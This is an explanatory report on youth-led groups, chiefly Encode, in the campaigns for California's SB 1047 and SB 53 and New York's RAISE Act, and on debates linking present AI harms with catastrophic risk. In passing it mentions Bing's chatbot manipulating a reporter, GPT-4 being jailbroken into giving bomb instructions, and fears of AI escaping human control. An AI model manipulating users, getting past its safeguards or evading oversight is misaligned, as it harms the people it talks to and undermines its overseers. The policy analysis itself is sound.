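# Youth-led groups in the campaigns for SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

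## Who are the youth groups, and what do "AI justice" and "catastrophic risk" mean?

Encode is an American advocacy organisation that campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was fifteen, and it was called Encode Justice until about 2024. It is one of a handful of youth-led groups in the field, meaning groups founded and run by people in their teens or early twenties. This report covers the campaigns for three state bills, which are California's SB 1047 of 2024 and SB 53 of 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), also of 2025. All three put duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models and are meant to prevent disasters on the scale of mass death, a very different problem from the bail algorithm that Encode first campaigned against.

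### The two concerns

AI justice is the view that AI policy should start from harms that fall unequally on people, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost work. Encode began in response to an algorithmic risk assessment, a score computed from data about a defendant to predict whether they will reoffend or fail to appear in court. In a January 2024 interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Revanur described coming across an investigation of one such tool by the news organisation ProPublica. The tool wrongly marked Black defendants as future reoffenders about twice as often as white ones. Such a mistake can keep someone in jail, and people can object to it without forecasting future technology. Harms that AI systems already cause are usually called present harms, and they also include sexual deepfakes and chatbots that endanger minors.

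Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from AI, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over the system. As an example, Revanur said that researchers had used an AI model meant for drug discovery to design tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons within hours. The example shows why people worry, but the model produced only a list of candidate molecules, which somebody would still have had to make. None of the three bills would have covered either this model or the bail algorithm, Revanur's other example, because both are small, specialised systems far below the size at which the bills would apply.

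People who work on AI sometimes include both concerns in the same range of risks. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter listing risks that ranged from the entrenchment of existing inequalities, through misinformation, to loss of control and human extinction. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1047, opens with that passage. A page later, the committee's staff describe what the bill would achieve and quote only the part about extinction.

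In 2023, people concerned with AI justice and people concerned with catastrophic risk argued in public. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied within days that the letter ignored how AI companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a huge scale and concentrating power in a few hands. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. To many ethics-oriented researchers, the companies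 seemed to be talking up future products to avoid rules on current ones. Safety-oriented researchers answered that a law to prevent mass deaths is of little use if it is passed after they happen. The Future of Life Institute went on to support SB 1047 in the bill's first months, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it, so Encode was joining a coalition that already had critics on the justice side.

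### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. That definition is too vague for a law, so the three bills mostly use size to decide which models they cover. As SB 1047 stood in June 2024, its duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. They also covered a new version of such a model if the developer used at least 3 × 10^25 further operations to adapt it.

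The smallest computing clusters that SB 1047 regulated had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, one of these would need a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. A real training run would take longer because it never gets full speed out of the hardware. In its spring 2024 letter of support, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), Encode told legislators that models of this scope "do not yet publicly exist", so it was asking for a law on future models.

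SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 computing operations but dropped the $100 million cost threshold. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the model must also be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act also used thresholds of computing cost and operations, according to Andrews in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

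People on several sides have questioned using size as a stand-in for danger. After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened a group of experts, who cautioned against thresholds based on the developer because a small company can build an influential and risky model. They gave the Chinese firm DeepSeek as an example, and trade associations then quoted them in arguing against SB 53's revenue test. From the standpoint of AI justice, a simpler problem is that a bail-scoring or hiring tool needs hardly any computing power, so a law with a computing-power threshold will not cover it, wherever the threshold is set.

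### Sponsors in Sacramento and in Albany

In California a legislator *authors* a bill and an outside organisation *sponsors* it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, authored both SB 1047 and SB 53. A California Senate press release on SB 1047 lists three senators as coauthors and three organisations as sponsors: Encode Justice, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, a group that campaigns on economic policy and corporate power. The sponsors of SB 53 were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group for AI safety laws. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), by the Senate Rules Committee, lists these three under the heading "Source", which suggests that the bill originated with its sponsors.

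A sponsor helps draft the bill, finds witnesses for it and lobbies for votes. The drafting mostly happens in private, but the 2024 committee analysis of SB 1047 gives some evidence of the sponsors' role. The bill exempted harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the AI model. The committee's staff worried that this exemption might cover a robot that stabbed several people, since its maker could have stabbed them just as easily. "The author and sponsors" explained that they had meant to exempt only information that anyone could find elsewhere, such as online. The staff thus treated the sponsors as able to explain the clause's purpose, but this doesn't show which of the three organisations had worked on it, or whether Encode had written any of the bill.

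The work with witnesses is easier to see. When the Assembly's privacy committee heard SB 1047, its chair allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes apiece, and everyone else could give only a name, an affiliation and a position, according to the transcript from CalMatters, a Californian news organisation. Wiener's witnesses for SB 53 were Adam Billen of Encode and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, and according to CalMatters he introduced each of them as a sponsor. Sponsors also make public statements about their bills. On the day of the veto, the three sponsors of SB 1047 promised in a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), to keep working for AI safety laws. The following July Encode AI (2025) welcomed Wiener's amendments to SB 53 and named itself as a co-sponsor.

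In New York, as in Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, and Encode was a supporter. Billen, by then the group's vice president of public policy, praised the bill's passage in a statement to Andrews and compared it with the failure to legislate on social media in time. An outside group in Albany may do much of what a sponsor does in California, including drafting, but it gets no official title. The difference in Encode's title between the two states therefore does not show how hard it worked in each.

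### Encode, Design It For Us and the Young People's Alliance

Revanur grew up in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, the child of two software engineers. She told the Bulletin that Encode began as a campaign of 20 or 30 students, many from her own school or neighbouring ones, against a California ballot measure on bail. By the time of the interview, it had about 900 high-school and college members in 30 countries. It had expanded its work to facial recognition, disinformation and job losses, and then to catastrophic risk.

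The other two main youth groups worked on social media before AI. Zamaan Qureshi and Emma Lembke led Design It For Us, a coalition that grew out of the 2022 campaign for California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a law on how online services treat users under 18. Lembke had earlier founded LOG OFF, a youth movement about social media use, while still at school. The coalition works mainly on platform design: what platforms show minors, what data they collect, and which features keep young users scrolling. Sam Hiner's Young People's Alliance started in North Carolina and has also spent much of its effort on social media, particularly the algorithms that choose what young people see.

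An analogy with social media connected both groups to SB 53, though neither's main work concerned computing thresholds or biological weapons. In September 2025 Design It For Us and Encode headed a joint letter supporting the bill. Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) argued that the state should act now to avoid repeating the harms that came from leaving social media unregulated for more than a decade.

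### Which youth groups took a position

California's committee analyses list the organisations that have registered a position on a bill. For SB 1047, the Senate Judiciary Committee's list of April 2024 has 41 supporters and the Assembly committee's list of June has 39. Encode is the only youth advocacy group named on either. Design It For Us and the Young People's Alliance are on neither. Two student clubs, the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard and MIT AI Alignment, are on both. They might count as youth-led because students run them, but they exist to study catastrophic risk and have no background in campaigns on present harms. The other supporters are mostly safety research groups, start-ups and investors.

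SB 53 drew more youth groups, and some joined late. The Senate's list, verified on 9 September 2025, includes the Center for Youth and AI and the Youth Leadership Institute. Two days later, the Assembly committee's list included the Center for Youth and AI, Design It For Us, the Young People's Alliance and the Youth Power Project. A group with "youth" in its name is not necessarily led by young people. Each house keeps its own list, so a group's absence from one is weak evidence of when it joined. But the newcomers on the Assembly's list also include Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action and several other child-safety organisations that signed the joint letter later that month, so Design It For Us and the Young People's Alliance most likely joined with that coalition. The length of these lists is also a poor measure of support, because the Assembly committee's list includes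 Encode three times, as "Encode", "Encode Ai Corporation" and "Encode Justice".

Encode is the only youth group in Andrews's account of the RAISE Act vote. No youth group appears as a registered opponent of either California bill in these four lists.

Encode was nearly the only youth group to back SB 1047, the bill with the strictest duties. At least three or four others joined it in supporting SB 53, but Encode was the only youth group to sponsor either bill.

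### The three bills

According to the list of versions in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener amended the bill ten times between its introduction and its final form. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gives the dates each house passed that form. Early Assembly vote counts can change because members can add their votes after the roll call. For SB 53, the Senate's analysis has an early Assembly count of 45–7, while LegiScan's *CA SB53* has the final count of 59–7. The 41–9 count for SB 1047 in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) is also from the first reports. SB 53's introduction date comes from FastDemocracy's *SB 53*, and the RAISE Act's effective date comes from a notice that Mondaq, a legal news service, published in April 2026.

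| Bill | Introduced | Final passage | Outcome | Encode's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | 7 February 2024 | Assembly 28 August 2024 (41–9 in first reports); Senate 29 August 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | Co-sponsor |
| SB 53 (California) | 7 January 2025 | Assembly 12 September 2025 (59–7); Senate 13 September 2025 (29–8) | Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 | Co-sponsor |
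| RAISE Act (New York) | March 2025 | 12 June 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, with amendments to follow; it takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Supporter |

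## How did a student campaign against a bail algorithm come to take up catastrophic risk?

The investigation that led Revanur to campaign was about COMPAS, a risk score that Northpointe sold to courts and jails across the United States. Northpointe computed the score from 137 questions. Defendants answered some of them, and staff filled in the rest from criminal records. The company told ProPublica roughly what went into the formula, such as education and whether the defendant had a job, but kept the calculation secret.

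### What ProPublica found about COMPAS

Jeff Larson and three colleagues explained their method in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). Through a public-records request they got the scores of everyone whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people whom the county had assessed before trial, since it mainly used the score to decide whom to release, and looked them up in the county's criminal records. A defendant counted as a reoffender if the police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving aside traffic tickets and some minor local offences. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated anything from 5 up, which Northpointe labelled medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. These are the results for Black and white defendants with two full years of records:

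| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a medium or high score, a false-positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23% (349 of 1,488). Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have had a low score (48%, against 28% of Black defendants).

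Northpointe rejected the analysis. The main statistical reply, from the company and several academics, was that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure, because a judge looking at a score doesn't yet know who will reoffend and needs to know how far to trust the score. ProPublica had also reported that 63% of Black defendants with a medium or high score were arrested again, compared with 59% of white defendants with such a score. By this measure, COMPAS was about equally reliable for both groups and, if anything, slightly harsher on white defendants.

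Both sides had calculated correctly, but they could disagree because the two groups had different rearrest rates, 51% for the Black defendants in the table and 39% for the white ones. A score that is equally reliable for both groups will flag a larger share of the group that reoffends more, and so will wrongly flag a larger share of it. That group also has proportionally fewer non-reoffenders, so the wrongly flagged people make up a larger share of them. By the table's numbers, if COMPAS had been adjusted to bring the false-positive rate for Black defendants down to 23% while keeping its flags 63% reliable, it would have missed 62% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. No score that makes mistakes can have the same reliability and the same rates of both kinds of error in two groups with different rearrest rates.

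The rearrest rates are open to question. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data. That makes the 51% and 39% too high and also affects the 63% and 59%. It doesn't affect the false-positive rates, which involve only people with no new arrest. Rearrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, that bias enters the data used to check the score. ProPublica quoted Canadian researchers who had raised this possibility about a different risk score.

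So when Revanur spoke of "staggering rates of racial bias", she was taking one side in a dispute about what bias means. Her side is reasonable, since Northpointe's reply is no comfort to someone jailed because of a false positive. But human judges who predict reoffending face the same mathematical constraint. A gap in false positives therefore can't show on its own that an algorithm is worse than what it would replace, which in California was cash bail.

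### Proposition 25

Under cash bail, defendants stay in jail before trial unless they can pay. In 2018 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 10, by Senator Robert Hertzberg, to end that system. Courts would instead have used algorithmic risk assessments to help decide whom to release. The bail-bond industry stood to lose its whole business in the state, and it collected enough signatures to force a referendum. SB 10 went on the November 2020 ballot as Proposition 25, with a yes vote to keep the law.

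This put some unlikely allies on the "no" side. The bail companies wanted to keep cash bail. Civil-rights and human-rights groups, including the California NAACP and Human Rights Watch, objected to the algorithms that would replace it because they expected those to discriminate too. Other reformers backed the "yes" side. According to Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech* (2021), supporters of SB 10 presented algorithms as a cure for racial bias.

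Revanur also thought cash bail was unjust, but she expected its replacement to be no better. In the summer of 2020 she and 15 other teenagers began campaigning against the measure by writing op-eds, running phone banks, holding events and working with community organisations around the state. Their argument relied on the ProPublica study, and Revanur described the tools that California would adopt as "very similar" to COMPAS. The study was only indirect evidence, because it covered one score in one Florida county, and Proposition 25 did not name COMPAS, so courts could have chosen a tool with different error rates. The students' case was stronger than this suggests, though, because any tool that predicts arrests equally reliably for two groups will tend to produce the same kind of gap in false positives when one group is arrested more.

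Voters rejected Proposition 25 by about 13 percentage points, so SB 10 never took effect and California kept cash bail. On its old website, Encode Justice wrote that it had "helped defeat" the measure in coalition with other groups. A stronger claim would be hard to support, because the bail industry had run its own well-funded campaign against the measure and there is no way to tell how many votes the students' calls changed.

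### Facial recognition, schools and the White House

After the vote, the students kept the group going and looked for other algorithms to campaign against. Revanur told Mic she had come to see that the problem extended far beyond criminal justice, to health care, voting rights and employment. By December 2021, the group's homepage carried the slogan that algorithms "are being used as tools of oppression". The group's executive team consisted of twelve high-school students and three college students.

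Its main campaign at that point, Stand Up to Surveillance, was for a federal ban on government use of facial recognition. Damilola Awofisayo, the group's director of external affairs, had a personal reason to support it. At a summer camp, facial-recognition software had matched her name with a picture of someone else, and she missed the first week of activities. She first thought this was bad luck that could happen to anybody, but researchers had found that such software was much worse at recognising Black people, especially Black women.

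That objection, like the one to COMPAS, is about errors. The students also had an objection that would apply to software that never made a mistake. Alexandra Raphling, a high-school senior who edited the group's blog, told Mic that constant surveillance would violate people's rights even with "perfect algorithmic neutrality". Revanur said of these algorithms that "they're dangerous when they're accurate, and they're dangerous when they're not." So by 2021 the group already had a reason to worry about AI that works well, and worry about catastrophic risk is mostly about such AI. However, the students feared what a police force or a school would do with facial recognition that worked as intended, and they wanted a ban. None of the three frontier bills would ban a type of model, and they are partly a response to the danger that an AI system might do things nobody intended.

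Much of the surveillance work was local. Encode Justice claimed to have contributed to ordinances restricting surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle. The surveillance work also led to the group's first involvement with the White House. In 2022 the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, was drafting the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on how automated systems should treat the public. Revanur told the Bulletin that her group first made contact with the office early that year. The project then stalled while OSTP changed leaders, and over the summer the students contacted senators to revive it. In July, Revanur and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, wrote an op-ed in The Hill urging the nominee for OSTP director to make the Blueprint a priority. OSTP published the Blueprint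 that October.

The evidence of influence is stronger here than for Proposition 25, because some of it comes from the official in charge. Alondra Nelson, who led the work as OSTP's acting director, told The Washington Post that Encode Justice had brought the policy issues "to life". She mentioned the students' accounts of facial-recognition cameras in school hallways and the anxiety that constant surveillance caused them. The published Blueprint advises against continuous surveillance in education and other settings. But civil-liberties groups had been asking for limits on surveillance for years, so the students may have reinforced a point that OSTP would have included anyway.

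The Blueprint was also voluntary. Revanur called it "a great starting point" but complained that nobody could enforce it, and she wanted "regulations with real teeth". The group kept this preference for binding law in its later work on frontier models.

### The change of 2023

None of the campaigns up to this point concerned catastrophic risk. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during Revanur's first year at Williams College in Massachusetts. On 1 May 2023 she led ten youth organisations, including Design It For Us, in sending a letter to congressional leaders and OSTP. They asked the government to put more young people on AI oversight and advisory boards, and to "improve technical literacy in government". Revanur complained to Politico that the staff she met in congressional offices nearly always handled the judiciary or commerce and had little technical knowledge. In the same article,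 which Encode reposted, she said "We were somewhat skeptical about the risks of generative AI" and called the letter "a marking point that we're pivoting".

The letter shifted the group's focus only slightly. Neither of the requests that Politico reported concerned catastrophe, and a group that cared only about biased algorithms could have supported both. But Politico also reported that Revanur's "aha moment" came from a New York Times article that February about a chatbot that seemed seductive and conniving. The chatbot, Microsoft's Bing, had declared its love for a reporter and urged him to leave his wife.

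The chatbot's behaviour raised both concerns. A chatbot that manipulates the person talking to it is a present harm, and Encode later campaigned against companion chatbots on those grounds. Safety-oriented researchers were alarmed instead that Microsoft had released the chatbot without intending or foreseeing this behaviour. Politico reported that in the preceding weeks people had grown more worried about AI that deceives and manipulates, and about the possible development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work.

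From then on the group worked on both. In July 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris invited Revanur to a White House discussion with civil-rights and advocacy leaders. Revanur said they discussed ChatGPT in classrooms, algorithms and young people's mental health, and risks from advanced AI. That September she told TIME that lawmakers had taken far too long to consider regulating social media, and she saw the delay as a warning about AI. The group added "potential catastrophic risk" to the list of causes on its website. It also published a joint statement with the Future of Life Institute and then, in spring 2024, a platform called AI 2030.

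By January 2024 Revanur was giving different reasons. She told the Bulletin that "new and unanticipated risks of catastrophic harm" had become apparent over the previous year. Besides the drug-discovery model, she mentioned that people had "jailbroken" GPT-4, or bypassed its safeguards, and made it produce bomb-making instructions. She also said systems were "slipping out of our control". Her group was therefore shifting towards preparing for such threats, without "losing sight" of the harms people already faced.

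These examples don't explain the change very well. The jailbreak shows that GPT-4's safeguards were weak, but not that the model gave anyone information they couldn't have found elsewhere, and SB 1047 would later exempt harms from information available elsewhere. The drug-discovery experiment was already more than a year old when Revanur announced the pivot. When it was published, in March 2022, her group was busy with school surveillance and the Blueprint. She seems to have changed her mind about AI first and then found these cases more worrying.

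That fits what she said in May 2026 to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit with roots in effective altruism that gives career advice to people who want to work on large-scale risks. She recalled that in 2020 she had expected society to hand over more and more authority to AI, with criminal justice as her main example. She had thought the danger was that AI "wouldn't be good enough", and that people would defer to biased or unreliable systems because it was efficient. Friends who knew about her advocacy tried with arguments to persuade her to take more advanced AI seriously, without much success. After ChatGPT came out, she used language models every day and felt "humbled by how wrong and how dismissive" she had been. By 2026 she feared instead that society was underestimating what AI could do and failing to prepare for it.

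The campaign against the bail algorithm and the concern about catastrophic risk share a worry that people will give AI systems authority they shouldn't have. A judge setting bail trusts a score that is less accurate than it looks, while in the catastrophic case people rely on an extremely capable system and then can't control it. When Revanur changed her view of how capable AI would be, her worry grew from bad predictions to a possible disaster.

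Her memory of 2020 may be slightly oversimplified. The remark about algorithms that are "dangerous when they're accurate" dates from 2021, so she was not worried only about AI that fails. She was also speaking six years later, to a sympathetic audience. But her account is unflattering, since she admits that she was wrong and that good arguments failed to persuade her, and it matches what she told Politico at the time about having been sceptical. Money seems unlikely to explain this first step, because in May 2023 the group's main funder was the Omidyar Network, which is better known for backing critics of big technology companies than for work on catastrophic risk.

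ChatGPT gave Revanur good reason to distrust her earlier forecasts, since she had expected much less of the technology, but it was much weaker evidence of catastrophe. A chatbot that can write a decent college essay may still be no use to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and AI's faster-than-expected progress doesn't settle whether people will lose control of it.

### When "Justice" left the name

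In the January 2024 interview Revanur also defended the name "Encode Justice". She had chosen it to suggest building justice into technology from the start rather than stopping technology, and she believed its message "still holds true". The group was still using the name that June, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, praised its chapters' work (EFF, 2024). In September she signed an op-ed supporting SB 1047 as founder and president of Encode Justice, and the sponsors' joint statement on the day of the veto also used the old name.

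Encode Justice most likely shortened its name to "Encode" in the last three months of 2024, after it had campaigned for SB 1047 and more than a year after it turned to catastrophic risk. An article in The Guardian used the shorter name soon after the veto, but that is weak evidence of a change because Mic had used it in 2021. Legal documents are better evidence. On 27 December 2024, the group's lawyers filed Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024), asking to give the court its views in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. They named their client simply as "Encode", and Encode (2024) used the same name in a press release announcing the brief two days later.

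Encode does not appear to have publicly explained the change. On its 2026 website, it warns that AI could "enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty, and even entirely escape human control". Racial bias is not in that list, but Encode gives no reason for its new name on the website or in its December 2024 press release. It is not known whether the group dropped "Justice" because its priorities had changed or for a more ordinary reason, such as wanting a shorter name.

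## What arguments connect present harms to catastrophic risk, and do they hold?

In October 2023, almost six months after Revanur announced that Encode Justice was pivoting, the group and the Future of Life Institute proposed a single policy to address both present harms and catastrophic risk. The institute had called for the six-month pause that March.

### A federal licence for AI

In their open letter *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute asked eight members of Congress, including Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, for a tiered federal licensing system like the one Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. It would have covered general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrow AI (systems that do one kind of task), with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would have tested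 for bias, discrimination and manipulation, as well as loss of control and help with making weapons of mass destruction. Before deploying an advanced system, developers would have had to show that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

This plan was more ambitious than any of the three state bills. A bail algorithm would probably have needed a licence as a high-risk use, and developers of the most advanced models would have had to prove them safe before release. The groups also wanted binding international agreements, more influence for civil society and the public, and a new federal agency similar to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The comparison is weak because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need the agency's approval before selling them.

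Eight days earlier, Human Rights Watch (2023) and 86 other human-rights and civil-rights organisations had asked Congress to centre its work on AI's current impacts. Like Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, they wanted legislation and wanted Congress to listen to more people outside the industry. But those two groups told Congress to "reject the false choice" between present harms and future catastrophes.

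### The AI 2030 platform

In May 2024, while Encode Justice was co-sponsoring SB 1047, five of its members, none older than 22, published a much broader programme, *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues). *AI 2030* makes 22 demands of governments and companies, under headings such as trust, rights and the economy. The table sorts the demands by the concern they mainly address.

| Main concern | Demands | What they include |
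|---|---|---|
| Present harms | 13 | Labels on AI-generated content and political advertising; limits on deepfakes; a right to opt out of chatbots and content algorithms; independent audits for bias; redress for people whose rights a system has violated |
| Work and the sharing of benefits | 4 | A global retraining fund; research money for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them; openness to a universal basic income; help for emerging economies and less environmental damage |
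| Catastrophic risk | 3 | A treaty against fully autonomous offensive weapons; a global authority to limit dangerous capabilities and monitor large-scale computing; national rules on training and testing advanced models, with liability for negligence |
| Both present harms and catastrophic risk | 1 | A global research institute working on fairness and on keeping AI under control |
| Neither | 1 | Investment in AI for peacekeeping |

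Some of these placements are debatable. The weapons treaty could count as a response to present harms, because armies already use semi-autonomous drones. But most of the list concerns AI justice however one sorts it, and only the demand for national rules on advanced models closely resembles SB 1047.

That balance may explain who signed the AI 2030 platform. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophic risk, signed it, and Maya Wiley, who heads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, did too. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four researchers who had rejected the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, also signed. She had told Reuters at the time of the letter that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Her signature suggests that she could accept catastrophic risk as part of a programme that also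 took present harms seriously, though it doesn't show that she would have put a frontier bill first.

In an interview reposted by Encode, Revanur called the platform a "to-do list" for the group itself. Neither the platform nor the licensing letter contains a full argument for linking present harms with catastrophic risk. The reasons appear in various op-eds and interviews by the group and in articles by researchers with similar views.

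### Do the two kinds of harm share a cause?

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two AI researchers, had helped to draft the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and to collect signatures for it. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, answered critics who thought the statement was a distraction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many present harms happen because AI systems don't reliably do what their makers intend, and because the organisations that rush to use them rarely answer for the results.
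2. If AI systems become far more capable, the same conditions could lead to a catastrophe.
3. So making developers more accountable would reduce both kinds of harm.

One of Brauner and Chan's examples is an algorithm that was meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. Its designers used past spending as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The designers had given the system the wrong goal, though nobody had set out to discriminate. Many safety-oriented researchers expect people to lose control of advanced AI in the same way. Their other main example is the Dutch tax authority, which used AI risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. The tax authority isn't a company, so unaccountable companies can't be the whole cause of such harms.

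Ethics-oriented researchers largely accept the first premise. Mitchell and her co-authors replied to the pause letter on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They demanded that companies document their training data and answer for what their products generate (DAIR, 2023).

However, problems with the same cause may need different remedies. The remedy for the health algorithm was to have it predict illness instead of spending. That change wouldn't stop someone from using a chatbot to plan a biological attack, where the problem is that the chatbot does what its user wants. Brauner and Chan concede that work on present harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction.

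They respond by choosing measures broad enough for both, such as outside audits and human oversight of critical decisions. Audits are the strongest example, because auditors have already exposed racial bias in facial recognition and could also check whether a model tries to escape human control. But auditors find only what they look for. Measuring racial gaps requires records of the people a system has judged, while testing whether a model can help with bioweapons requires knowledge of biology. The shared cause is a good reason to let outsiders inspect AI companies, but a much weaker reason to expect an inspection for catastrophic risk to catch discrimination too.

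*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI can also be a cause of catastrophe in its own right, and describes ways it might worsen dangers from other sources. AI 2030 warns, for instance, that disinformation will destroy trust in institutions, and a government that nobody trusts may handle a pandemic badly. Where such a link exists, reducing a present harm also helps to prevent a disaster, but it is hard to find such a link for a biased bail score.

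*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) similarly calls the split between safety-oriented and ethics-oriented researchers a "false binary", since many people hold views from both sides and both sides worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability. It also identifies one real disagreement, about how likely AI is to get out of control. Many safety-oriented researchers think this will eventually be possible, while many ethics-oriented researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. People who disagree on this will also value a law on catastrophic risk differently, even if they blame the same companies.

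*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) describes four ways to handle the divide: confrontation, disengagement, "compartmentalized coexistence", and "critical bridging" by working on research problems that matter to both sides. AI 2030's proposed research institute would be a form of bridging. A group that campaigns for one bill on deepfakes and another on frontier models is closer to coexistence.

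### Can one set of rules address both?

The licensing letter relied on a more practical argument:

1. Independent evaluators can test AI systems for bias as well as for dangerous capabilities.
2. One licensing law can require both kinds of test.
3. So Congress doesn't have to choose between present harms and catastrophic risk.

This is possible in principle, but a test for weapons instructions suits a licence better than a test for bias. An evaluator can check before release whether a model gives usable instructions for a weapon. Whether the same model is biased depends partly on how people use it, because a flaw that hardly matters in a poem may keep someone from getting a job when an employer uses the model to sort applications. Developers would also have had to show that their systems were "fair" without knowing which measure of fairness applied. The COMPAS dispute was over which measure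 to use, and a licensing agency would have had to take a side in it.

The letter partly answers this by including high-risk uses, which would have let regulators test a hiring tool in the setting where employers use it. AI 2030 goes further and calls for monitoring after deployment.

A more serious objection is that a licence meant to prevent one harm may worsen another. Some months before the letter, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, opposed strict licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He warned that it would concentrate power and probably fail to make anyone safer. DAIR had listed concentrated power among AI's present harms, so this objection matters to the justice side too. The tiers would have protected makers of low-risk tools, but not a university or small company that wanted to release a powerful model openly.

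Companies' safety policies suggest that the same rules can cover present harms and catastrophic risks, but that companies don't usually write such rules on their own. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026) found that most frontier developers' policies concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and have no safeguard that discrimination would trigger. The two exceptions are Nvidia's policy, which includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

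Another argument concerns which rules to write first. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, civil society participants published a statement, AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues*, in which they called action on established harms "the critical groundwork" for dealing with later risks. The signatories included the Algorithmic Justice League and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. If the same institutions can deal with both, starting with documented harms has an advantage, because regulators can learn from real cases. A safety-oriented campaigner would answer that years of bias audits won't teach an agency to recognise a model that can help build a pathogen, and that there may not be years to spare. The better order therefore depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive.

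### Does social media show the cost of waiting?

Revanur has used the example of social media since at least 2023, and in September 2024 Revanur and the actor Jason George opened their op-ed for SB 1047 with it. They recalled the early hope that social media would spread democracy, and wrote that by the time people understood its harms, "it was too late". As an argument:

1. Lawmakers left social media alone until its harms were widespread and the platforms were hard to change.
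2. AI is spreading in the same way and could do greater damage.
3. So lawmakers should regulate AI before the damage happens.

The social media example may better support acting first on AI harms that are already documented. Revanur had told TIME that lawmakers were slow to act on social media even after its effects "had been well documented". If so, their mistake was to ignore evidence. It is also only one example, and an opponent of regulation could cite a technology whose early critics were wrong. Even the harms of social media are less settled than the op-ed implies. A 2023 press report on youth activists, which Encode reposted, noted that research was still developing and had also found social benefits for young people.

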